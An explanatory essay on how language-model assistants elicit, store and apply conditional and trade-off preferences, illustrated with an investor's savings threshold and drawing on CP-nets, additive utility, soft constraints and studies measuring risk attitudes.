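# Eliciting conditional and relative preferences from users with language model interfaces

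## What conditional and relative preferences are, and where a conversation can lose them

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking, offering choices or observing answers. Decision analysts developed careful interview methods for it, and computer scientists have long tried to automate them. Much of this work now happens in conversation with assistants built on language models. A user can say in one sentence what they want, under what circumstances they want it, and what they would give up to get it. An assistant that keeps only the first part can continue to give wrong advice that sounds attentive.

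An investor might tell such an assistant, "Put my money in shares once I have six months of expenses saved, and in bonds until then. I'd give up about one point of yearly return to halve the chance of a large loss." Her condition is common. Financial planners often recommend a reserve of three to six months of living expenses, according to *Financial Foundations*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms. This reserve lets a person take investment risk without having to sell at a loss when an unexpected bill arrives.

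Suppose she spends 3,000 a month, so her target is 18,000, and she currently has 11,000 (all figures are invented). The assistant recommends bonds and saves the note "prefers low risk". For the next year the note does no harm. She asked for bonds while her savings were below the target, so anyone checking the advice would find it correct. Then the reserve reaches 18,000 and she receives a bonus of 10,000. She opens a new conversation and asks where to invest the bonus. The assistant relies on the note and recommends bonds again, even though she had asked for shares once her savings reached the target.

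The note records that she prefers less risk, but it omits the savings threshold, the switch to shares, and how much she would give up for safety. It also presents a limit set by her savings as a personality trait. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2022), the EU securities regulator's guidance for investment advisers, place a client's ability to bear losses under her financial situation and her risk tolerance under her objectives. FINRA's *Financial Tips for New Investors* has beginners consider both how comfortable they are with market swings and how much they can afford to lose. With 11,000 saved, the investor had little ability to bear losses, but nothing she said suggests a general dislike of risk, and she was planning to buy shares.

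### Absolute, conditional and relative preferences

An absolute rule applies in every circumstance, no matter what a person must give up to follow it. For example, a person with a severe peanut allergy wants no peanuts at any meal, however good or cheap the dish.

A conditional preference changes direction or strength depending on a stated circumstance. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011), a paper on how computers can represent preferences, gives the example of a diner who wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. If a waiter asks "red or white?" before the diner knows the soup, there is no correct answer yet. A preference's conditionality is the part that determines when it applies. A system has lost that part when it behaves the same whether or not the condition holds, like a waiter who pours white with both soups. The investor's first sentence also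 expresses a conditional preference, which depends on savings.

A relative preference, or trade-off preference, concerns how much of one good a person would give up for another. A tenant might pay an extra 100 a month for a commute twenty minutes shorter, but not an extra 300. The investor's second sentence expresses this kind of preference. Suppose her current fund has an expected return of 6% a year and a 10% chance of a large loss. She would move to a fund with an expected return of 5.5% and a 5% chance of such a loss, but not to one with an expected return of 3.5% and the same 5% chance, because she would give up half a percentage point of return for the extra safety but not two and a half. An assistant given only "prefers low risk" has no reason to treat the two offers differently.

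Asking about each good separately does not show how much of one a person would trade for another. The tenant prefers a low rent to a high one and a short commute to a long one, all else being equal, but those preferences don't determine whether to take the cheap distant flat or the expensive near one. Boutilier and colleagues point out that "all else equal" statements in general imply no stance on trade-offs. Settling a trade-off requires stronger information, such as a weight for each good.

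Plain statements of preference also tend to have unstated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, all else being equal, but not when the red is poisonous and the white is not. In this everyday sense, even "prefers low risk" is always true of the investor, since she would presumably choose the safer of two funds with the same return. The note becomes a problem when a model later treats it as "avoid risk", an absolute rule she never gave.

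### Hardening and softening

A system can therefore err by turning a conditional or relative preference into an absolute rule, as happened to the investor, or by treating a firm limit as one consideration among several. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for the memory of AI systems, illustrates both errors. A summary may shorten "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts", and a model that plans a dinner from the shorter version has less reason to rule out a dish with traces of nuts. In the opposite case, an invented character, Sylas, draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation, and a system that stores "draws elaborate maps" records a rare event as a habit. This is a pattern of behaviour rather than a preference, but losing the condition is the same kind of error.

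Firm limits extend beyond allergies. *Protected Values* (1997), a psychology paper, is about values that people resist trading against anything else, especially money. It theorizes that such values express rules about actions rather than consequences, and predicts that people who face a trade-off will get angry or deny that they have to make one. An assistant that asks a client how much extra return would persuade him to hold tobacco shares may get a flat refusal. That refusal may be accurate, but it may also be less absolute than it sounds, because people often relax a protected value when the violation is small or improbable.

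If a developer instructs the model to treat every stored preference as binding, the allergic diner is safe, but the investor stays in bonds indefinitely. Treating every preference as flexible helps the investor but endangers the diner. The harm also differs in severity, since one wrong meal can kill the diner, while the investor loses a little return each year and may never trace the loss to a stored note. Keeping track of which kind of preference the user expressed seems better than applying one policy to all of them.

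### How an assistant retains what a user said

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text until it can continue text plausibly, then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Its answers draw on that training and on its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the current conversation and any documents the user has supplied. In a long conversation, the software may replace early turns with a summary to make room. A new conversation starts without the text of earlier ones.

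Persistent memory is the usual way round this. The software around the model saves notes between conversations and inserts some of them into later context windows. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested several commercial models with memory in the form of a bulleted list among their instructions, introduced as things remembered about the user from earlier conversations. If such a list records the investor's first conversation only as "prefers low risk", the model has nothing else from that conversation to work with. Here, "preference record" means whatever a system keeps of a preference, whether that is a summary, a memory entry, a list of rules or a set of numerical weights.

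Researchers who test these systems have thousands of answers to grade, so they often use a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the answer and an answer key, and returns a verdict. Garg and colleagues compared their judge with human graders and found that it identified the type of error correctly 98.4% of the time. The two judges in Cahyono's tests agreed with each other on 82% of the items they graded, but this measures agreement rather than accuracy, since two judges can agree and both be wrong.

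### The steps between a sentence and a decision

Six steps separate the investor's wish from the recommendation for her bonus: the question, her answer, the model's interpretation, the summary or memory entry, its retrieval, and its use in a decision.

The wording of a question can keep someone from stating a condition. "Would you say your appetite for risk is low, medium or high?" doesn't allow the answer "low until I have 18,000". ESMA asks firms to make their questions specific, to avoid gathering several items through a single question, and to show clients examples of possible losses and returns and assess their response. These examples come close to asking for a trade-off, but they are less helpful for finding conditions unless the adviser also asks what would have to change for the client to answer differently. ESMA does list circumstances that may matter, including job security, a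 new child and an upcoming property purchase, and it expects firms to consider how a significant change would affect the assessment.

Even a good question can get an incomplete answer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, observe that users lack perfect introspection and that a specification has to anticipate awkward cases its author has not thought of. The investor has probably never considered whether she would want to sell her shares if a broken boiler took her savings back down to 14,000. Her instruction can mean that once she has six months of savings she can buy shares and keep them even if the reserve later shrinks, or that she should hold shares only while the reserve is intact.

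The third step is interpretation, where the model has to settle on one reading of the preference. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who enjoys tennis articles and may be following the professional circuit or trying to improve a serve. In the investor's case, "my money" could mean everything she owns or only what she has beyond the reserve, and she gives no figure for "a large loss". The model can ask about these points or guess. If it guesses, the guess doesn't appear in the conversation, so the user has no occasion to correct it.

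At the fourth step the system writes something down, and what it records depends heavily on its developers' instructions. *Mem-PAL* (2025), a design for an assistant with long-term memory, tells the model to generalise a user's specific preferences under one heading into a single sentence, a "more abstract and broadly applicable principle", even when the list contains only one experience. This may be helpful for a taste in music, but abstraction removes details like the investor's clause about savings. *Deep Personalization* (2026), which describes an assistant for desktop computers, instead asks for concrete entries of the form "when X, do/don't Y", and gives sharpening a condition as one reason to rewrite an entry. The investor's rule about savings fits that form easily. The return she would give up for safety fits it less well, because "about one point of return for half the chance of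 a large loss" is a rate of exchange, which a list of when-then rules can only approximate.

An entry that preserves the condition still has to reach the model when it is relevant. Retrieval software typically returns the few stored entries closest in meaning to the new question. If the system has split the investor's sentence into "wants to invest in shares" and "is building up six months of expenses", a question about a bonus may retrieve one without the other. The model also needs her current savings balance, which was never part of the preference. Without it, the assistant can't tell whether the condition is met unless it asks her.

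In the last step, use, the model has the full preference in its context window and must work out whether it applies. *BenchPreS* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat and now needs a letter asking a court clerk for more time to file. The user still has this preference, but jokes and emojis don't belong in the letter. *PairPref* (2026) isolates the same difficulty by keeping the preference and the request fixed and changing only the situation, so that the model should apply the preference in one case and ignore it in the other.

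Small losses at these steps add up. Suppose, for illustration, that interpretation, summary, retrieval and use each have a 90% chance of keeping a condition, independently of one another. Then only about 66% of conditions survive all four steps (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and making one step perfect raises that only to about 73%. The independence assumption is doubtful, however. The survival rate could be as high as 90% if the same awkwardly worded conditions fail at every step, or as low as 60% if each step loses a different tenth. A test of the final recommendation alone cannot distinguish between these cases or identify the step at fault.

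For that reason, most studies examine one part of the sequence. Formal theory covers the record, particularly which conditions and trade-offs a given format can express. Research with questionnaires and gambles covers the question and the answer. It tests whether people have stable attitudes to risk and whether different ways of asking reveal the same ones. To study the system's questions and its interpretation of the replies, researchers often use simulated users, which are language models that answer from a hidden set of preferences. The researchers then know the true preferences exactly, but real people may answer quite differently. Experiments with human participants, like those of Li and colleagues, cover the question, the answer and the interpretation together, and compare the model's predictions with the person's own judgments on new cases.

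Tests of memory start with a clearly stated condition and follow it through summary, storage and retrieval. Tests of use, such as *BenchPreS* and *PairPref*, give the model an intact preference and vary the situation. Audits of advice also examine use. The researcher changes one fact about a client and observes whether the recommendation changes. An audit of the investor's assistant would submit her instruction and her question about the bonus twice, once with 11,000 in savings and once with 18,000, and check whether the advice changes from bonds to shares.

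## Formal models of conditions and trade-offs

A preference record can include a condition or a trade-off only if its format can express it. The investor needs a format that can express the savings threshold at which she switches from bonds to shares, and the rate at which she would trade return for safety. Theorists have proved what several common formats can express, and their proofs apply to any software that ranks options using these formats.

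### Additive utility and reversals

An additive utility scores an option by adding up separate values for its features:

U(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features, each v turns a feature into a number, and each w is that feature's fixed weight. The format suits trade-offs because the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. The investor would give up about one point of yearly return to bring a 10% chance of a large loss down to 5%. One percentage point less chance of loss is therefore worth 0.2 points of return to her:

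U = return − 0.2 × chance of a large loss

Her current fund, with a 6% return and a 10% chance of loss, scores 4. The fund with a 5.5% return and a 5% chance of loss scores 4.5, so she moves to it. The fund with a 3.5% return and the same 5% chance of loss scores 2.5, so she refuses it. Boutilier and colleagues note that some engineering design researchers assume this form from the start and ask users only for the weights.

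The system still has to choose a formula, because her sentence fits more than one. She spoke of halving the chance of a loss, and the formula above adds fewer points for each successive halving. The score "return − log₂(chance of loss)" is also additive and fits her words just as well, but it rises by one point at every halving. The two formulas give different results for a move from a fund with a 6% return and a 4% chance of loss to one with a 5.4% return and a 2% chance. She would stay under the weighted formula (5.2 against 5.0) and move under the logarithmic one (4.0 against 4.4). Economists describe attitudes to risk with a curve of this kind over amounts of money, which the next section covers.

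Her condition doesn't fit at all. Let u be the value of her savings position and v the value of what she holds. Once she has her reserve, she prefers shares:

u(reserve full) + v(shares) > u(reserve full) + v(bonds), so v(shares) > v(bonds).

Until then she prefers bonds:

u(reserve not full) + v(bonds) > u(reserve not full) + v(shares), so v(bonds) > v(shares).

The savings term cancels both times, leaving two inequalities that cannot both hold. Adding more features with their own weights does not help, because an additive score always implies that a person's ranking of one feature's values stays the same whatever the other features are. Decision theorists call this property preferential independence, and a reversal violates it.

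A system may fit an additive score to her choices anyway. Suppose it has ten choices, nine made while she was still saving. The additive score that matches the most choices ranks bonds above shares in every case. It gets nine right and misses only the one she made with a full reserve. A developer who looked only at the 90% accuracy would not notice that the score leaves out the condition.

Conditions that change only the strength of a preference can also reverse it once one option carries a fee. Someone might pay up to 300 a year to hold shares rather than bonds when his reserve is full, but only up to 100 when it is not. If holding shares carries a yearly fee of 200, he chooses shares when the reserve is full and bonds when it is not.

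One interaction term, a number that counts only when two features occur together, repairs the score. Let s be 1 once the reserve reaches 18,000 and 0 before that, and let h be 1 for shares and 0 for bonds:

U = 10s − 2h + 5sh

With a full reserve, shares score 13 and bonds 10. Without one, shares score −2 and bonds 0. The exact numbers hardly matter as long as the weight on shares is negative alone and positive when the 5 is added, but s has to switch at the threshold. If a developer replaced s with her balance as a fraction of the target, the same weights would favour shares above 7,200, and she would have been in shares with 11,000 saved.

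The harder problem is knowing which terms to include. Ten two-valued features form 45 pairs. If a preference about one feature depends jointly on two others, the model needs a three-feature term, and there are 120 possible triples. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) lists generalised additive utilities among the compact formats for preferences. These assign values to small groups of features, so someone has to find the right groups first. GUIDE, an elicitation method tested on simulated users, keeps a mixture of weights and rules.

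### Conditional preference networks

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, record the conditions on preferences directly, without numbers. Boutilier and colleagues designed them for people who can rank a few options but can't be expected to supply a full utility function.

To build a conditional preference network for the investor, an analyst first chooses the variables: her reserve (full or not full) and her holding (shares or bonds). For each variable, the investor names its parents, the other variables that can change her preference about it. Her holding has one parent, the reserve, and the reserve has none. The network has two boxes, with an arrow from "reserve" to "holding". Each box gets a conditional preference table with one line for every combination of parent values. The reserve's table has a single line, full over not full, which she never stated but her saving suggests.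 The holding's table has two lines: shares over bonds if the reserve is full, and bonds over shares if it is not.

Every line carries an "all else equal" reading, so it compares only outcomes that agree on everything else. That is enough to rank all four outcomes. With a full reserve, shares beat bonds. Bonds with a full reserve beat bonds without one, since those two outcomes differ only in the reserve. Without a full reserve, bonds beat shares. Writing ≻ for "preferred to":

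(full, shares) ≻ (full, bonds) ≻ (not full, bonds) ≻ (not full, shares)

*Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 1999) derives the same ordering from two abstract features and notes that it is surprising how far so little information goes. Part of the surprise is that the parent feature takes priority. Violating the investor's preference about the reserve leaves her worse off than violating her preference about the holding, although nobody asked her which matters more. This seems harmless for the investor. But on this reading, a diner who says she prefers fish soup to vegetable soup has also said that she prefers fish soup with the wrong wine to vegetable soup with the right one, when she may have meant only that she likes fish soup.

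A problem also arises if she doesn't care which soup she gets, as long as the wine matches. "Indifferent, all else equal" makes the two soups equally good with red wine, and equally good with white. Fish with white then beats fish with red, which equals vegetable with red, which beats vegetable with white, which equals fish with white. This makes fish with white better than itself, so no ranking satisfies the network. Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging the two variables into one, or letting each depend on the other. An assistant can often avoid the problem, because many conditions are facts rather than choices. For example, it can take the savings balance as given and use the matching line of the table, without comparing having savings with not having them.

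A CP-net cannot represent the strength of a preference or an exchange rate. The investor's table ranks shares above bonds, but does not show whether she would give up a tenth of a point of return for them or three points. Adding variables for return and chance of loss still would not capture her second sentence, because "all else equal" statements leave trade-offs open. Boutilier and colleagues also explicitly set aside uncertainty, including the user's attitude to risk, so the network treats "shares" as a certain outcome.

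### The cost of comparing two outcomes

Finding the best outcome in a CP-net without cycles takes time proportional to the number of variables. A program fixes any variables whose values are already known, then works from parents to children, giving each remaining variable its preferred value.

Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can be much harder. To prove that one beats the other, a program must find a chain of improving flips, each of which changes a single variable for the better according to its table. Two flips show that the investor prefers bonds with a full reserve to shares without one: she switches to bonds, then completes the reserve. For networks of two-valued variables, Boutilier and colleagues prove that the cost depends on the shape of the arrows:

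- If the network is a tree, in which every variable has at most one parent, the search takes time proportional to the square of the number of variables.
- If variables can have several parents but the arrows form no loop even when one ignores their direction, the time is still polynomial, provided the number of parents stays bounded.
- If the network allows such loops but has at most one directed path between any two variables, the problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm for such problems avoids running times that can grow exponentially in the worst case.

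They left open the exact difficulty for acyclic networks in general. Alanazi and colleagues report a later linear-time method for trees and a proof that comparison in arbitrary consistent networks, including cyclic ones, is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe is harder still.

These results describe worst cases, and ten two-valued variables have only 1,024 outcomes, which a computer can search instantly. The results matter more for an assistant that stores conditional preferences as a list of sentences and uses a language model to read the list and compare two options. The model may get short chains right, but it doesn't run a search that would guarantee the right answer for long ones.

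Many applications answer only the easier question of whether the network permits ranking one option above the other. A program can do this quickly enough to sort a whole list of products without contradicting anything the user said. Where the user's statements leave two products unranked, the program chooses their order.

### Limits, penalties and priorities

Developers often record preferences as constraints instead. A hard constraint admits or excludes an option. A soft constraint assigns each possibility a level of desirability or a penalty, and the program combines these into an overall rating. In *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2003) had product configuration in mind, where a manufacturer has hard limits on which parts fit together and soft ones on delivery times, while the customer has conditional preferences. They observe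 that soft constraints are awkward to elicit because people find it easier to say "I prefer red wine to white" than "red has preference 0.7 and white 0.4".

Suppose the investor accepts a fund with a 5% chance of a large loss, and her assistant records 5% as her limit. The table shows the consequences for four invented funds. Its last two columns give each fund's return, minus a flat penalty for any fund whose chance of a large loss exceeds 5%.

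| Fund | Yearly return (%) | Chance of large loss (%) | Score at her own rate | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 3.0 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 8.0 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

At her own exchange rate, she prefers D. If the assistant treats her limit as a hard constraint, it excludes D and leaves her with B. It would reject D even if D returned 20% a year, although she never said that no return could justify a sixth percentage point of risk.

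The effect of a flat penalty depends on its size. A penalty of 2 points gives her D, and a penalty of 4 gives her B. Above 5 points, the gap between the highest and lowest returns on offer, the penalty acts as a hard limit whenever some fund meets the limit. A flat penalty is also the same for a 6% chance of loss as for a 60% chance, so a small one can let through a fund that is far too risky for her. A penalty of 0.2 for every percentage point of risk avoids both problems and is equivalent to her additive utility.

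Some soft-constraint models combine satisfaction levels by taking the lowest one instead of their sum. A fund rated 0.4 for safety and 0.9 for return then gets 0.4 overall, and raising its return doesn't change that score.

Lexical priority ranks options on the most important feature and uses the next one only to break ties. If an assistant turns "prefers low risk" into "safety first", it picks C. It would even choose a fund with a 0.9% chance of loss and no return over C. Of these formats, lexical priority is the furthest from what she said, but an assistant could easily adopt it by mistake because "safety matters most to me" sounds like an instruction to use it.

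A formal model can also introduce trade-offs that the user never stated. To prove that every acyclic CP-net has at least one complete ranking, Boutilier and colleagues build one by placing every outcome with the better value of a parentless variable above every outcome with a worse value. Domshlak and colleagues approximate CP-nets with soft constraints so that a program can compare any two outcomes in linear time. One version adds up weights and the other is lexicographic. Both preserve every preference that the network implies, but they lose some precision because they also give a result for pairs that the network left open. An investor who never stated an exchange rate can therefore end up with one chosen for computational convenience.

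Hard constraints remain the right format for firm limits such as a peanut allergy, where a good enough dish could outweigh any finite penalty.

### Questions that can reveal a condition

If someone asks the investor "shares or bonds?" while she has 11,000 saved, she will say "bonds", and so will a person who always wants bonds. Since both are equally certain to give that answer, it doesn't help tell them apart, and neither does asking again next week if her savings are still short. Also asking what they would choose with the full 18,000 does distinguish them, because the investor would switch to shares while the other person would still choose bonds.

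Alanazi and colleagues study a formal version of this. In their basic question, called a swap, the user chooses between two options that differ in one attribute and have the same given values for all the others. The answer gives one line of one preference table. To find out whether another attribute is a parent, meaning that the preference depends on it, the questioner changes that attribute in both options and repeats the swap.

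Repeating the swap with one circumstance changed at a time takes nine extra questions when there are ten attributes, and it can still miss conditions. Suppose a client wants shares only if his reserve is full and his job is permanent, and neither is true now. He will still say "bonds" if only one circumstance is changed, so the questioner has to change both to discover the condition. To rule out every possible condition on one preference among ten two-valued attributes, the questioner would have to ask about all 512 contexts.

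People's preferences presumably depend on far fewer circumstances than that, and the formal counts show how much this helps. If every attribute has at most k parents, Alanazi and colleagues show that an acyclic CP-net over n two-valued attributes has at most

(n − k) × 2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1

lines in its tables. For ten attributes this comes to 10 lines with no conditions at all, 19 with one parent each, 35 with two, and 1,023 with no bound on the number of parents. The questioner also has to find out which attributes are the parents, so even 19 lines may take more than 19 questions.

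Estimating an exchange rate requires a different sequence of questions. The investor's two answers about funds show that she would give up at least half a point of return to cut the chance of loss from 10% to 5%, but not two and a half points. Offering her the same reduction for one and a half points would halve that range, and each further offer could halve it again. Repeating the sequence with a different level of savings would show whether the rate depends on her savings.

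A conversational interface can use a single question, "Does that depend on anything?", to cover every circumstance, including ones the developer never listed as a variable. This only works if the user thinks of the condition when asked, and Li and colleagues observed that people lack perfect introspection. A swap under a changed circumstance is easier for the user, who only has to imagine one situation and choose.

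### When another question is worth asking

Questions take up the user's time, so an assistant can't ask all of them. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, a paper for the FORC symposium on responsible computing, model the choice between asking and guessing. A user has n yes-or-no preferences about some output, such as a holiday plan. People come in two types with opposite tastes. A share α belongs to one type and the rest to the other, and each person departs from type on each preference with probability p, which is below one half. The assistant knows α and p but not the user's type, which it can't ask about directly. It asks about k preferences, guesses the others, and gets B of them wrong. The user's utility is

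U = n − k − B

so that one question costs as much as one wrong guess. The best policy is to work out the user's likelier type from the answers and guess everything else accordingly.

With two equally common types, simple algebra shows when asking a question increases expected utility. If the assistant asks nothing, it gets half of the n preferences right on average, for an expected utility of n/2. If it asks one question, each remaining preference agrees with the answer with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so expected utility is (n − 1)(1 − 2p(1 − p)). For ten preferences, asking one question raises expected utility from 5 to 7.4 at p = 0.1 but lowers it to 4.7 at p = 0.4, because the answer then reveals too little about the other preferences. Park and colleagues state that for every n above 2, asking one question is better at some noise levels and asking none is better at others, though their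 proof only points to a plot for n = 3. The formula confirms the general claim, since asking one question is better at p = 0, where it yields n − 1, and worse as p approaches one half, where it yields only (n − 1)/2.

The result changes when one type of user is rare. If 90% of users belong to the majority, again with ten preferences and p = 0.1, an assistant that asks nothing and guesses the majority taste has an average utility of 8.2. Asking one question lowers the average to 7.4, since even an answer typical of the minority leaves the two types equally likely. Asking nothing is better on average, but it satisfies 9 out of 10 preferences for majority users and 1 out of 10 for minority users. Park and colleagues conclude that maximising average utility systematically under-serves people with unusual tastes.

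They then add a parameter for aversion to inequality, which gives more weight to the users who do worst. A little aversion can justify more questions. Strong aversion brings the number back down whenever p is above zero, because a user who answers every question ends up with a utility of zero under these penalties. They also tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with a penalty for each question of 0.3 times that of a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four when only the average counted, nine with considerable aversion to inequality, and all ten with more. The number did not fall again in this test, because even someone who answers ten questions at that penalty gains much more than they lose. The number of questions an assistant should ask therefore depends heavily on the penalty for each question, which the model assumes is the same for everyone.

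Park and colleagues do not model conditions. Each preference in their model is a fixed yes or no, and every answer is correct. Their accounting still helps with the question "does it depend?". A guess between two values is wrong at most half the time, so a question that costs one wrong guess never pays for itself through the preference it concerns. It has to improve other guesses too. A question about conditions can do that if the assistant will reuse the record. Suppose a share q of users have a condition, a user who has one mentions it when asked with probability h, and the answer would correct D later decisions. With c as the cost of the question, measured in wrong decisions, asking raises average utility when

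q × h × D > c

If 20% of users have a condition, 70% of those mention it when asked, and twelve later decisions depend on it, asking avoids an average of 1.68 wrong decisions per user. That justifies the question even if the penalty for asking equals one wrong decision. If only 5% of users have a condition, asking avoids an average of 0.42. An assistant that considers only the average would then not ask at a penalty of 1, though it would still ask at the 0.3 used in the sushi experiment. If it doesn't ask, it gets all twelve decisions wrong for the 5% who have the condition.

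The assistant can use different values of q for different users. For a one-off request, D is small and the question is probably a nuisance. A user who says she is still building up her savings strongly implies that her answer will change, so q is high for her, and the assistant should ask before it records "prefers low risk".

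## What questionnaires and gambles reveal about people's attitudes to risk

An assistant that records "prefers low risk" treats the investor's attitude to risk as settled and as something it can learn by asking. Psychologists and economists have tested for decades whether people have such settled attitudes, and the results depend a good deal on how they ask.

A risk attitude is how a person values an uncertain outcome against a certain one. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both put their chance of a table at 50%. Nate tries for a table there, while Kate books the mediocre place. They agree about the food and the odds, so an assistant that knew only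 those two things could not choose correctly for both.

### Ratings, lists of gambles and areas of life

The quickest method is to ask people to rate their own willingness to take risks. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2005), in *Individual Risk Attitudes*, asked roughly 22,000 people living in Germany to do this on a scale from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing). The scale has no unit, so a rating of 3 doesn't show how much return a person would give up for safety.

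Lists of paired gambles do produce an amount. In the best-known list, which Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002, option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60 and option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. The average payoffs in the fourth and fifth rows are:

40% chance: A = 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.6 × 1.60 = 1.76, and B = 0.4 × 3.85 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 1.60

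50% chance: A = 0.5 × 2.00 + 0.5 × 1.60 = 1.80, and B = 0.5 × 3.85 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 1.98

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, chooses A in the first four rows and B from the fifth on. Someone who still chooses A in the sixth row, where A averages $1.84 and B averages $2.35, gives up 51 cents on average to avoid the risk of getting 10 cents. In the last row B pays $3.85 for certain, so anyone who still chooses A has probably misunderstood the task.

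Clatterbuck and colleagues report that across the versions of the experiment that Holt and Laury ran, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, 13–29% risk-neutral and 6–15% risk-seeking. People were more cautious when the money was real, and became more so as the real prizes grew. The size of the prizes made little difference when the money was imaginary. A conversational assistant can usually offer only imaginary gambles, so it may underestimate how cautious its user would be with a large sum.

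Other questionnaires ask about separate areas of life. The best known is probably DOSPERT, the domain-specific risk-taking scale of Weber, Blais and Betz (2002). Dohmen and colleagues asked for separate ratings for driving, financial matters, sports and leisure, career, and health. Ratings in different areas correlated at about 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that people keep exactly the same order. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person who is more cautious than average in one area has about a two in three chance of being more cautious than average in another.

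Unlike the standard lottery measure, the general rating predicted every behaviour that Dohmen and colleagues studied, including smoking and holding shares. The rating for the matching area was typically the best predictor of any one behaviour. The journal version, *Individual risk attitudes* (2011), also compared the general rating with paid lottery choices that a representative group made at home, and the choices supported the rating.

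### How far the methods agree

If a person's attitude to risk stays the same across tasks, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 1,507 people aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each person completed six tasks that could affect their pay. Four involved choosing between gambles, including a version of Holt and Laury's list. In the fifth, participants inflated a balloon on a screen, earning a little with each pump and losing that balloon's earnings if it burst. In the sixth, they turned over cards that added to their winnings until they stopped or hit a loss.

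The researchers classed each person as risk-averse or risk-seeking by comparison with someone who maximises the average payoff. Everyone was classed as risk-averse in the balloon task, but only 21% were in the card task. Just 13% of participants received the same label in all six tasks, compared with 9% when the researchers randomly shuffled each task's results among them.

The tasks mostly did not rank people in the same order either. The fifteen correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, and ten were below 0.2. By the same bell-curve calculation, even the most closely correlated pair, two lists of gambles, would put a person on the same side of the average only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

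Pedroni and colleagues found that neither weak numeracy nor measurement error explained much of the disagreement. They also fitted a model that estimates how heavily a person weighs losses against gains. The median participant weighed losses 1.36 and 1.64 times as heavily as gains in two of the gambling tasks, but only 0.43 times as heavily in the card task. They interpret the results to mean that people partly construct a preference while answering, and that the task's format influences what they construct.

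That conclusion applies most clearly to gambles. The researchers deliberately chose dissimilar tasks, and they note that people's self-reports agree with one another much better than the gambles do. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), by several of the same researchers, used 39 measures and found evidence of a general and stable factor. People may well have a broad tendency to seek or avoid risk that a single gambling task measures badly. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, note that researchers have not agreed on which procedure is most accurate.

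### Whether people give the same answer later

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, an audit of AI financial advice, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyse two surveys that asked the same people the same question twice. In an American panel, 3,712 people chose one of four levels of financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009. Their answers correlated at 0.47, and 41% chose a different level the second time, though only 7.5% moved by two levels or more. The average answer hardly changed despite a financial crisis between the two interviews, so a general drop in willingness to take risks doesn't explain the individual changes.

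In Berlin, 109 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then again six months later, with no crisis in between. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.54. About a third of people changed their rating by two points or more, and one in six by three or more. At that correlation, if the average rating is 5, people who answer 9 will answer about 7 on average the next time.

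These figures mix careless answers with real changes, and two interviews can't separate them. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*, a study from rural Thailand, cites a review that found risk attitudes moderately stable over time. It also describes an older argument by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker that changes in prices and incomes can explain why people choose differently, even if their preferences stay the same. On their view, a person who answers differently after losing a job may have the same attitude as before.

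### One attitude, two decisions

Economists often describe a person's attitude to risk with a curve that assigns a utility to each level of wealth, and assume that people choose the option with the highest average utility. If the curve flattens as wealth rises, a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it, so the person is risk-averse. The natural logarithm is a common choice for such a curve.

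Take someone with logarithmic utility and an even chance of winning $60,000 or losing $40,000. The average gain is $10,000. With wealth W, she accepts when

½ ln(W + 60,000) + ½ ln(W − 40,000) > ln W

which is the same as asking whether the two proportional changes multiply to more than 1. At a wealth of $1,000,000 they do, since 1.06 × 0.96 = 1.0176, and she accepts. At $100,000 they do not, since 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, and she refuses. Her attitude is the same in both cases.

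She switches at exactly $120,000, where 1.5 × ⅔ = 1, but that threshold applies only to this gamble. For an even chance of winning $30,000 or losing $20,000, the same curve gives a threshold of $60,000. An assistant that watched her switch on the first gamble might note "takes risks only above $120,000", which looks just like the investor's savings condition. If she had $100,000, an assistant following that note would turn down the smaller gamble for her, even though she would want it.

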